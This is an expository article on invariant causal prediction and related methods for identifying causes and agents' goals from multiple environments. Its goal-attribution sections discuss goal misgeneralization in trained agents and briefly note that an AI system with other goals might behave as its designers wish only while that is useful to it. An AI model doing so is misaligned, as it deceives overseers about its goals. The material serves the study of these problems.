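# Identifying causes and goals from multiple environments: invariance-based methods and their limits

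## What a single environment leaves undetermined

Invariance-based methods in statistics and machine learning compare data from several settings to work out which features of the world produce an outcome. Researchers need more than one setting because features often occur together. If two features always appear together in one setting, both predict the outcome equally well, and more observations from that setting will not show which of them matters. The same problem arises when identifying the goals of agents, meaning animals, robots or programs that act towards some end. If two goals call for the same actions in one setting, watching the agent only there will not show which goal it has.

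In an invented example, engineers train a robot in simulated rooms and give it a reward each time it reaches a charging dock. The reward is a number that the training procedure tries to increase. In these rooms a red lamp hangs over every dock, and there are no other lamps. A spot that the robot can drive to could have both a dock and a lamp, only a dock, only a lamp, or neither, but training contains only the first and last kinds.

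| | Red lamp | No red lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Occurs in training: reward | Never occurs in training |
| No dock | Never occurs in training | Occurs in training: no reward |

A rule for which spots give a reward must answer yes or no for each of the four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Training fixes two of the answers, which leaves 2² = 4 rules: "dock", "lamp", "both" and "either". All four fit the training data perfectly and differ only in the empty cells. "Dock" and "either" predict a reward at a dock without a lamp, while "lamp" and "either" predict one at a lamp without a dock. One observation in each empty cell would settle the choice, but more observations from the filled cells would not narrow it. Using only two features also understates the problem. If every dock in training also hums, there are eight possible kinds of spot, training still shows only two, and 2⁶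 = 64 rules fit.

The four rules are also candidate goals, meaning outcomes that would explain the robot's behaviour so far. An observer who sees the trained robot drive to a dock under a lamp cannot tell which of the four it is pursuing.

### Environments, labels and equations

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of data or, for an agent, its own task dynamics (how actions change the situation). *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of ten countries that each supply a dataset and successive blocks of time in economic data. The robot's training rooms form one environment, and a warehouse with red lamps over the exits forms another. The difference between their distributions is a distribution shift.

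The label, usually written Y, is the outcome a predictor has to predict. For the robot's engineers, it is whether a spot yields a reward. In image recognition, it is the name of the object pictured. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can classify most of them by landscape alone, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Landscape is a spurious feature, which means that its relation to the label changes between environments. That relation stays the same for an invariant feature, such as the animal's shape.

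Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error over the pooled data, so it uses any pattern that lowers the error, spurious or not. Testing on held-out examples does not expose the problem, since they come from the same environment. Common practice even discards evidence that could help. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. The shuffle removed information about which patterns hold across writers.

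Researchers use a structural equation model to keep track of what changes and what stays the same. Each equation in the model gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The robot's rooms need three equations: the floor plan determines where the docks are, a lamp hangs wherever there is a dock, and a spot gives reward if it has a dock. An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. If the engineers start deciding where to hang lamps by coin toss, they replace the second equation, so docks still give reward but lamps are no longer related to it.

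A small numerical model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how badly ERM can go wrong. Let X₁ be Gaussian noise with variance σ². Let Y be X₁ plus fresh noise of variance σ², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing Y on X₂ gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.952 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.976 in one with σ² = 20, a difference that is easy to miss. At σ² = 10, the mean squared error is 10 for the prediction from the cause but only about 0.95 for the prediction from the effect, so ERM puts most of its weight on the effect. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, the prediction from X₂ rises to nearly a million, but Y does not change.

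In the numerical model, the spurious feature X₂ lowers the training error, whereas in the robot's rooms the dock and the lamp are tied. Statisticians would describe the empty cells as a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations never occur in the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the first case a structural failure and would expect two identically trained predictors to show the same defect. They call the second underspecification, where training can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed decide which one it returns. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only such arbitrary choices, and found that models with equal held-out scores behaved differently in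 tests designed to probe them. Breaking a tie need not reduce accuracy in the training environment, but a predictor that gives up X₂ has to accept a larger training error.

The word "spurious" is used in different ways, which can mislead. In statistics it means a non-causal relation that arises from coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, find that machine learning researchers often judge a correlation by its practical effects instead, such as whether it hurts performance on the task. Formal definitions can also conflict. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a feature as core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and as spurious if that distribution differs. In the numerical model, the effect X₂ would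 then be core, because given Y it is always Y plus noise of variance 1, and the cause X₁ would be spurious, because its spread given Y grows with σ². The definition suits the perception tasks that the paper studies, where the object gives rise to the pixels. Methods that look for causes instead use the distribution of the label given the feature.

A target is identifiable if the observed distributions or behaviour would determine it uniquely, given unlimited data. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses the term in this sense for causal graphs, which show which variables cause which. If a target is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not make it so. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes an extreme case in which all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian.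 Every subset of the measured variables then supports a linear model that looks invariant. With ten variables there are 1,024 such subsets, and the data give no reason to prefer the true causes.

In theory, a few well-chosen environments can resolve this. Montagna and Locatello prove that two environments besides the original one are enough to determine the whole causal graph, even when the relations are nonlinear. Their conditions include no causal loops, no hidden common causes, and an invertible map from the noise to the observed variables. They also require the noise behind every variable to shift, which is a strong requirement for data that nobody designed. The reasoning is the same as in a natural experiment, such as the economists Card and Krueger's comparison of employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which had not.

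### Two meanings of "causal target"

The phrase "causal target" can refer to two things. In statistics, it means the variables that cause a label. (Peters and his co-authors use "target variable" for the label itself.) Docks cause reward because the engineers wrote the reward function that way, and this would be true even if they had never trained a robot. When the subject is an agent, the causal target is the feature that organizes the agent's behaviour. This is a fact about the robot, and the feature may be the lamp even though docks cause the reward.

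*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward that the designers train on, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that the agent appears to pursue. In one experiment, the group trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then moved it to mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. The reward function had correctly rewarded reaching the line, but the agent had learned to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Goal misgeneralization is competent action in a new environment towards a goal other than the intended one. The group's better-known CoinRun experiments, with a coin in a video game, have the same structure.

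The two meanings require different observations. If the engineers put a dock in a dark room, they can learn what causes reward by checking whether that spot gives reward, and what the robot pursues by checking whether it drives there.

### Training a system and examining one

Several environments can be used to train a system to use the right feature or to find out which feature an existing system uses. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes these two tasks. Earlier work, including invariant risk minimization, enforces invariance during training, while the paper's method takes a trained model, alters features that should not matter, and checks whether the output changes.

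Success in training leaves the second task open. Suppose the engineers add dark docks and stray lamps to the training rooms, and the robot still collects full reward. They now know that its rule agrees with "dock" in all four cells, but not how it recognizes a dock. It may be relying on the hum. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that produced three models that gave identical answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different visual clues.

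Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem when trying to diagnose what agents had learned. They rebuilt the yellow-line experiment in a smaller maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, as if they cared about shape after all, while others still chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. The best explanation the researchers found is that each agent had learned to detect the line mainly through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. This explanation is only partial, since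 a regression that tested it had an R² of 0.56. But it does mean that both of the goals observers had proposed, "colour" and "shape", were somewhat off.

These results also show why correctly identifying a robot's goal does not solve the training problem. Engineers who learn that one robot follows the lamp know that they need to change their rooms, but not which changes will produce a robot that follows the dock. A second robot trained in the same rooms may also follow something else. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one trained model may not hold after retraining with another seed.

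A robot that ignores both a dark dock and a stray lamp may want a dock and a lamp together, or the new rooms may have confused it. To separate these explanations, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures the reward an agent earns where the true goal and the suspected proxy coincide, and how well it achieves the proxy in separating environments, where the two goals call for different behaviour. If both are high but true reward in the separating environments is low, incompetence is a poor explanation.

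Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs makes its goals harder to identify. A robot that heads for a stray lamp may want the lamp, or it may want a dock and expect to find one there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this problem is severe for language models, because observers are often unsure of both the model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations predict the same behaviour. With animals, observers can at least start from reasonable guesses about drives such as feeding and fleeing.

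In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals. They write that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design the environments. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions. In their own test, such an agent had to walk to a goal square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The success rate alone would not have shown this. They also examine the model's internal activations, partly because a system with other goals might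 behave as its designers wish for as long as doing so is useful to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Each description can be refined without limit, and looking inside the system does not help, because the observer still has to decide which goals to look for. This seems too strong for the robot, since testing a competent robot with a dark dock and a stray lamp will distinguish the four candidate goals. The objection does apply to the list of candidates, because the observer wrote it and may have left out the right answer, as happened in the colour-channel result.

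### Invariance as evidence

All of these methods use what stays the same while other things change as evidence of the target. A label's relation to its direct causes should be the same in every environment, provided that nobody interferes with the label's own equation. For an agent, the evidence is an outcome that it keeps reaching when its surroundings differ.

Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing in 1943 that causal relations are invariant. The methods need the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, which is much less secure. Some invariant rules are useless, such as one that ignores every feature and always predicts the same average. Others are invariant only across the observed environments, and a statistical test cannot check whether they stay invariant elsewhere.

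The evidence therefore depends on what changes between environments. The engineers could repaint the walls, enlarge the rooms and move the docks, but if each lamp moves with its dock, the two cells stay empty. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution and so count as a single environment. Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the researcher was looking for. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on procedurally generated levels that varied a great deal, but the agents still learned the wrong goals because the levels did not vary in the respect that mattered. In some cases, no change to the rooms would help. If the manufacturer wires the lamp into the dock so that neither works without the other, the engineers will never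 see a working dock in the dark, however many rooms they build.

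## Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2015 as a statistical procedure for inferring causes from invariance. It takes measurements of an outcome Y and several candidate predictors X₁, X₂, …, collected in at least two environments, and returns a list of predictors inferred to be direct causes of Y. The researcher chooses in advance how much risk of a false entry to accept. The list may omit some causes and is often empty.

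### The invariance assumption

In its basic form, ICP assumes that some set S* of the predictors satisfies the same linear equation in every environment:

Y = μ + Xγ* + ε

Here μ is a constant, and γ* is a vector of coefficients that are non-zero only for the predictors in S*. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the predictors in S*. μ, γ* and the distribution of ε must be the same in all environments. The predictors may have any distribution, which may differ between environments.

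Peters and colleagues deliberately stated the assumption without mentioning causes, to keep it purely mathematical. In a separate result, they show that the direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption if a linear structural equation model without loops generates the data, no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, and no intervention changes Y's own equation. This follows because interventions on other variables leave Y's equation unchanged, a property that econometricians since Haavelmo have called autonomy. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) traces the same idea into computer science, where Judea Pearl wrote of stable and autonomous relationships between causes and effects.

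Indirect causes need not satisfy the invariance assumption, because an intervention may change a link between them and Y. An incomplete set of direct causes may also violate it.

The condition on Y's equation rules out some changes to the robot's rooms. The engineers may move the docks or rehang the lamps, but if they rewrite the reward function in one building so that lamps also give reward, docks no longer satisfy the assumption. Researchers need not know which variables an intervention changed, only which environment each observation comes from. In a genetic experiment, they can usually tell whether they interfered with Y. When they cannot tell, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set if it is invariant in all but a few environments.

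Bühlmann shows that, among linear predictors, the causal coefficients in γ* minimize the worst-case prediction error over all environments that leave Y's equation unchanged, however strongly those environments disturb the other variables.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

ICP has three steps:

1. For each subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that S satisfies the invariance assumption. The significance level α is a small number such as 0.05.
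2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the predictors that belong to all of the remaining subsets.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the first step. One predicts Y in each environment from a regression fitted to the other environments, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The other is faster. It fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (actual values minus predicted ones) across environments. When the set of predictors is empty, both tests check whether Y itself looks the same in every environment.

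The proof that ICP rarely returns a false cause takes a few lines. Let S* be a set that satisfies the assumption. The hypothesis for S* is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test does not reject it, S* is one of the accepted subsets. The output Ŝ is the intersection of the accepted subsets, so it then contains nothing outside S*. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test does not reject S*) ≥ 1 − α.

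ICP needs no correction for multiple testing, even though ten predictors require 1,024 tests, which at level 0.05 can produce dozens of chance rejections. A false cause can enter the output only if the test wrongly rejects S*. As long as S* is accepted, wrongly accepting another subset can only shrink the intersection, and wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but never beyond S*.

The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so an empty output always satisfies it. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare Y with, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no causes. Given unlimited data, adding environments may add causes to the output but never removes them.

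### A worked example

Suppose X₁ has variance 1 in environment A and variance 4 in environment B. In both, Y is X₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Environment C is like A, except that the noise in X₂ has variance 4. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each subset of X₁ and X₂, with the variance of the error in brackets.

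| Predictors used | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | 0 (2) |
| X₁ | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| X₂ | ⅔X₂ (⅔) | ⅚X₂ (⅚) | ⅓X₂ (1⅓) |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (½) | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (½) | 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ (0.8) |

The first case uses environments A and B, with enough data for the tests to detect every difference. The tests reject the empty set because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and they reject {X₂} because both the coefficient and the error variance change. They accept {X₁}. They also accept {X₁, X₂}, because the best prediction from both variables is their average in either environment. The two accepted subsets share only X₁, so ICP correctly returns {X₁}.

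X₂ belongs to an accepted subset even though it is an effect of Y, because neither A nor B disturbs the equation for X₂, and X₂ therefore carries the same information about the noise in Y in both environments. In C, the noise in X₂ is larger, so the best weight on X₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the tests reject {X₁, X₂}. An effect of Y can thus belong to an invariant set as long as no environment disturbs the effect's own mechanism.

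ICP would have found the right answer from environments A and B alone, because it takes the intersection of the invariant sets. A researcher with the same data who chose the most accurate invariant set would have picked {X₁, X₂}, whose error variance is half that of {X₁}, and would have mistaken X₂, an effect, for a cause.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves a general version under two conditions. "Descendant activation" requires that any set containing a direct or indirect effect of Y has a relation to Y that changes between at least two environments. "Parent activation" requires the same of any set that omits a direct cause. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects.

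Either condition can fail alone. Environments A and B lack descendant activation, which is why {X₁, X₂} passes. Environments A and C lack parent activation. Y has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. Disturbing an effect of Y can rule that effect out, but it does not show what the causes are. (Which interventions are enough to reveal them all is a separate problem, with its own theorems.)

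Even when both conditions hold, more than one set is usually invariant. A variable unrelated to Y can be added to X₁ without changing any prediction, and data from more environments will not rule it out. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, which ICP recovers by intersecting the invariant sets.

### False selections in simulations and in yeast

Peters and colleagues tested the guarantee on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP included a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, in line with the theory. Every method they compared it with had error rates of 40% or more in some systems. ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54. A researcher who can tolerate some false causes may therefore prefer another method.

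The group also applied ICP to yeast, using the activity levels of 6,170 genes in 160 wild-type samples and 1,479 deletion strains, each lacking one gene. The wild-type samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other, and each gene in turn served as Y. For example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the deletion strains than in the wild type, so the test rejects the empty set. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for another gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only YPL273W passes.

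Researchers can also use deletion strains to check ICP's predictions. If ICP identifies gene X as a cause of gene Y, they can look at Y's activity in the strain that lacks X. Peters and colleagues split the strains into three groups so that the strain used to check a prediction was never used to make it. They counted a prediction as a hit if Y's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1% of its wild-type distribution. A randomly chosen pair counts as a hit about 9.2% of the time.

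ICP returned eight pairs that the group could check, and six were hits. Random guessing would produce more than four hits in eight less than 0.1% of the time. Two established methods that search for causal graphs had two hits each among their eight top-ranked pairs, and rankings by correlation had one or two.

This is good evidence that the pairs ICP returned were much better than chance, but eight pairs is few for so many genes. To make the search feasible, the group preselected ten candidate causes for each gene, tried subsets of at most three, and kept only results with a single cause. The hit rate also depended on these choices. When the group relaxed the requirement that some model fit the data well, the same version of ICP returned 21 pairs with nine hits, or 43%. The check is also more lenient than the theory, because it can count a gene's indirect effects as hits, while ICP is supposed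 to find direct causes.

The two misses also matter, because even one false cause would have been unlikely under the model's assumptions. The group had set α at 0.01 after correcting for the number of genes. Their possible explanations for the misses include nonlinear effects, hidden variables, deletions with side effects, and true causes that the check misclassified.

When its assumptions fail, ICP may return no causes rather than false ones. For example, a hidden variable can make the true causes look non-invariant, and the tests may then reject every subset. A worse case is when the tests reject the true causes but accept a wrong set. Peters and colleagues prove that, under certain further conditions, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, and none of its effects.

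### Empty output and exponential search

ICP returns an empty list whenever two accepted subsets have no member in common. In the robot's training rooms, where docks and lamps coincide, {dock} and {lamp} both pass, and their intersection is empty. With limited data, the same thing happens when two predictors are merely hard to tell apart. Li and Goeman (2026) note in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* that ICP is especially conservative when causes are strongly correlated with other predictors. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions.

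A study of American schooling shows how much uncertainty can remain even when the output is not empty. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 pupils to look for causes of getting a bachelor's degree. They had no experiment, so they split the pupils into two environments, those who lived within ten miles of a four-year college and those who lived further away. Such a split is legitimate if the splitting variable is not an effect of Y, and here the distance came before the degree. Of 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. For each coefficient, they combined the confidence intervals from all the accepted subsets, which gives wide intervals. At the 90% level, only the intervals for the pupil's test score and for having a father without a college degree excluded zero.

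The number of subsets is also a problem because it doubles with every additional predictor, so 30 predictors give more than a billion subsets. ICP can sometimes stop early, such as when the empty set passes, but it must complete the search to return a non-empty list. Researchers can limit the search by assuming that Y has only a few causes. They can also discard predictors that are not needed in a regression on the pooled data. If this screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee drops to 1 − 2α. Bühlmann notes that screening also requires faithfulness, a condition that rules out causal effects that cancel each other exactly.

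Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential running time in general, unless a widely held conjecture is false. They consider a simplified problem with only two environments. The algorithm is given the exact covariances among the predictors, and between the predictors and Y, in each environment. It only has to say whether some non-empty subset of the predictors gives the same regression coefficients in both environments, with the coefficients not all zero.

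This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. (An algorithm is fast if its running time grows only as a power of the size of the input.) The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "v₁ is true or v₂ is false or v₃ is true". Gu and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a pair of environments that has one invariant set for each satisfying assignment. A fast algorithm for detecting invariant sets would therefore also solve 3SAT fast.

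Collecting more data does not help, because the input already contains exact covariances. A version of the proof that uses a randomized translation covers cases in which the target is identifiable, so the difficulty is not only due to having too many invariant sets to choose from. An identifiable target can still be impractical to compute. This is a worst-case result, however, and particular datasets may be much easier.

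Choosing the best few predictors for an ordinary regression is also NP-hard, but fast approximations still predict reasonably well. Gu and colleagues show that, under the same conjecture, invariance has no equally general fast approximation, because the error of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

### Nonlinear tests

ICP also works for general relations, which do not have to be linear. The researcher tests whether the distribution of Y, given the predictors in S, is the same in every environment. The same coverage proof applies, because it requires only that the test rarely rejects S*. Bühlmann lists software for both the linear and nonlinear versions.

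A test with that property is hard to find in practice. Under the hypothesis, the environment gives no further information about Y once the predictors in S are known. Patel points out that no test of this kind of hypothesis is valid for all distributions. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time. If a test errs that often on S*, the proof guarantees a list free of false causes only about half the time in the first case, and never in the second. The best design Patel found still rejected somewhat too often.

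A nonlinear test also needs the environments to overlap. If X₁ lies between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 5 and 6 in another, no cases with equal X₁ can be compared across the two. Strong interventions make differences easier to see, but they can remove this overlap. A linear model avoids the problem by assuming that the line continues across the gap.

### Learning more from the same tests

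Li and Goeman reduce the number of empty answers by changing what ICP reports. They first assign each predictor a p-value, which is the largest p-value of any subset that leaves the predictor out. If it is small, every subset without that predictor fits badly. ICP returns exactly the predictors whose p-value is at most α.

They then use the accepted subsets to make statements about groups of predictors. For any group, the researcher counts how many of its members each accepted subset contains and takes the smallest count. With probability at least 1 − α, every group contains at least as many true causes as its smallest count, again because S* is probably among the accepted subsets. In the robot's case, {dock}, {lamp} and {dock, lamp} all pass, and the empty set fails if some rooms have proportionally more docks than others. The smallest count for the pair is then one, so the researcher can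 conclude that at least one of the two is a cause, even though ICP returns nothing.

One set of simulations had ten predictors, eight of them true causes, and eleven environments with 50 observations each. At α = 0.05 and with weak interventions, ICP found 1.37 causes on average. The new lower bound on the number of causes averaged 3.24. It uses no additional assumptions or data, but it does not identify which predictors are causes.

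Li and Goeman also offer a procedure that identifies specific predictors as causes, with a weaker guarantee than ICP's. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false causes in the list, whereas ICP limits the probability that the list contains any false causes. In a simulated dataset with α = 0.1, ICP returned three predictors and the new procedure returned five, all of them true causes. With weak interventions and a small α, however, the new procedure sometimes found fewer causes than ICP.

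Their version also returns all the predictors if the tests reject every subset, whereas the original returns none. The guarantee is the same as long as the invariance assumption holds, but the original convention is safer when it does not. Both new procedures still require a test for every subset.

### Faster searches

Other researchers avoid testing every subset by accepting extra assumptions or weaker guarantees. Gu and colleagues propose an ordinary regression with a penalty on each coefficient, which is larger for predictors whose inclusion could make the predictions differ more between environments. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A large enough penalty gives the causal solution if the method's conditions hold. The computation required depends on the structure of the data.

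A researcher may also prefer a setting between these extremes. Suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, with camels on sand in the same proportions. An invariant predictor ignores the landscape. This is wise if the next environment might reverse the pattern, but it discards useful information if most cows there still stand on grass.

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) introduces NegDRO, which avoids the search by looking for coefficients whose prediction error is the same in all environments. According to Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, NegDRO relies on a linear model of the whole system and on interventions that add something to the variables. ICP needs a model only for Y. Zhang et al. also warn that when the environments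 do not differ enough, NegDRO and several similar methods may return non-causal predictors that ICP would leave out.

Zhang and colleagues try to keep ICP's protection while searching faster. For each predictor, they look for the most nearly invariant subset that leaves it out. If even that subset is clearly not invariant, the predictor must be a cause. They search by branch and bound, which can discard large families of subsets without examining each one and gives a limit on how far its answer could be from the best possible.

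Invariant causal prediction requires both the regression coefficients and the variance of the prediction error to stay constant across environments. An example from Gu and colleagues shows why constant coefficients are not enough. Let Y have variance 1, and let X₂ be Y multiplied by ½ in the first environment and by 2 in the second, plus noise of variance 1. The regression of Y on X₂ has a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, so X₂ looks invariant even though it is an effect of Y. The error variance, however, changes from 0.8 in the first environment to 0.2 in the second, which shows that the relationship is not invariant.

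The faster version of ICP, which compares residuals from a pooled regression, can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a predictor has mean zero and the same variance in two environments of equal size, but its slope is 1 in one and −1 in the other. The pooled slope is zero, and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both environments, so the test does not detect the change.

In simulations and on data from a controlled physical system, Zhang and colleagues' procedure found more of the true causes than ICP did, while keeping false ones within the chosen limit. Their guarantee is asymptotic, becoming exact only as the sample grows, whereas ICP's holds at any sample size for which the underlying test is valid. Branch and bound can still take exponential time on the hardest problems.

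## Which interventions identify the causes

Invariant causal prediction can find a cause only if the environments differ in a way that reveals it. With unlimited data, it returns what Peters and colleagues call the identifiable causal predictors, those that belong to every truly invariant subset. With one environment, it returns none because the empty subset is always invariant.

Adding an environment can lengthen the list of identified causes but never shorten it. The list is the intersection of all subsets whose relation to Y has not been found to differ between environments. A subset that has already failed this test stays excluded when a new environment is added, and some of the remaining subsets may now fail too. The intersection is then taken over fewer subsets, so it keeps all its members and may gain some. Merging environments can shorten the list, because differences between the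 merged environments can no longer be used to exclude subsets, although pooling two small datasets does give the tests more power.

### Interventions that are enough

Peters and colleagues prove that several designs identify all the direct causes of Y. They assume a linear Gaussian model without loops, in which the researcher measures every variable and no intervention changes Y's equation. In each design, one environment has no intervention, and the table shows what must change in the others.

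| Change in the other environments | Further conditions | Environments needed for ten predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one predictor at a time | The chosen value is not the predictor's usual mean | 11 |
| Alter the noise of one predictor at a time | The mean or variance of the noise changes | 11 |
| Alter the noise of all predictors at once | The changes are random and independent | 2 |
| Alter or fix only the "youngest" direct cause of Y | Every other direct cause of Y also directly causes this one, and the coefficients are generic | 2 |

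The first design intervenes on every predictor because its proof relies on an intervention on one particular predictor, and the researcher does not know in advance which one. If a subset omits a cause, its residual is the noise in Y plus a weighted sum of one or more predictors, all with non-zero weights. At least one of these predictors does not influence any of the others in the sum. Fixing it at an unusual value changes the mean of its own term but not the other terms, so the mean of the residual changes and the subset fails the test.

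The third design needs only two environments. In the second environment, the change to each predictor's noise is random, so it can differ from one observation to the next. Peters and colleagues describe this as pooling many interventions into a single dataset, and give the example of gene deletions that also disturb other genes. The researcher does not need to know which intervention produced which observation.

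The fourth design is the most economical. A direct cause is the youngest if it does not influence any other direct cause of Y, even indirectly. For example, let X₃ = X₂ + ε₃ and Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε, with all noise variances equal to 1. X₃ is then the youngest cause. Suppose that the variance of ε₃ rises to 3 in a second environment:

- With no predictors, the variance of Y rises from 6 to 8.
- With X₂ alone, the coefficient stays at 2, but the error variance rises from 2 to 4.
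- With X₃ alone, the coefficient falls from 1.5 to 1.25, because X₃ is now a poorer stand-in for the missing X₂.

Only the pair passes, so ICP finds both causes even though the researcher disturbed only X₃. If the researcher disturbs X₂ instead, X₂ passes on its own and ICP misses X₃. If X₂ did not influence X₃, disturbing X₃ would reveal only X₃. The theorem does not require the researcher to know which cause is the youngest, but a researcher who doesn't know can choose it only by luck. The result therefore explains why one intervention is sometimes enough, but is less useful for planning an experiment.

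Bühlmann wrote in 2018 that such special cases were far from a complete understanding of when the causes are identifiable. Patel has since described the invariant sets exactly, including for nonlinear relations, but in terms of which subsets must have a changing relation to Y. To turn this into a design, Patel gives a sufficient condition for ruling out every subset that omits a cause. The condition is that, for each direct cause, some environment shifts that cause's distribution given the other direct causes, and the effects of the shift do not cancel.

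### When effects cancel

Peters and colleagues show with a small example what can go wrong. Let Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε and X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃, where X₂ is pure noise with mean zero and the same distribution as ε₃. The researcher fixes each cause in turn, which looks like the first design in the table:

1. Without any intervention, X₂ cancels out, so Y = ε₃ + ε.
2. With X₂ set to zero, X₃ = ε₃, so again Y = ε₃ + ε.
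3. With X₃ set to zero, Y = X₂ + ε. This has the same distribution as before, because X₂ is distributed like ε₃.

Y therefore looks the same in all three environments. The empty set passes, and ICP returns no causes.

This requires several coincidences. The direct effect of X₂ on Y is +1 and its indirect effect through X₃ is −1, so the two cancel. The noise in X₂ matches the noise in X₃. Both interventions fix a variable at its usual mean, which the theorem forbids. Setting X₃ to 1 instead of 0 would shift the mean of Y to 1 and expose the problem.

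Exact cancellation violates faithfulness, and it has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. Near-cancellation is a bigger practical problem. Suppose the coefficient of X₃ in Y's equation is 0.9 and all noise variances are 1. The variance of Y is then 1.82 without intervention, 1.81 with X₂ set to zero and 2 with X₃ set to zero. ICP would now find both causes given unlimited data, but a test at the 5% level that compares the variances 1.82 and 2 needs about 1,700 observations from each environment to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

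In nonlinear systems, an effect can also vanish without any fine-tuning. Patel points out that a shift in one cause may saturate Y, pushing it into a range where the other causes no longer affect it. Strong interventions could make this more likely.

### Environments that disturb few variables

Suppose that X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes Y, and the environments differ only in the variance of X₁. The empty set fails the invariance test, but {X₁} and {X₂} both pass. ICP returns only the variables common to every set that passes, so it returns nothing. If an environment also disturbed X₂, {X₁} would fail and ICP would identify X₂ as the direct cause.

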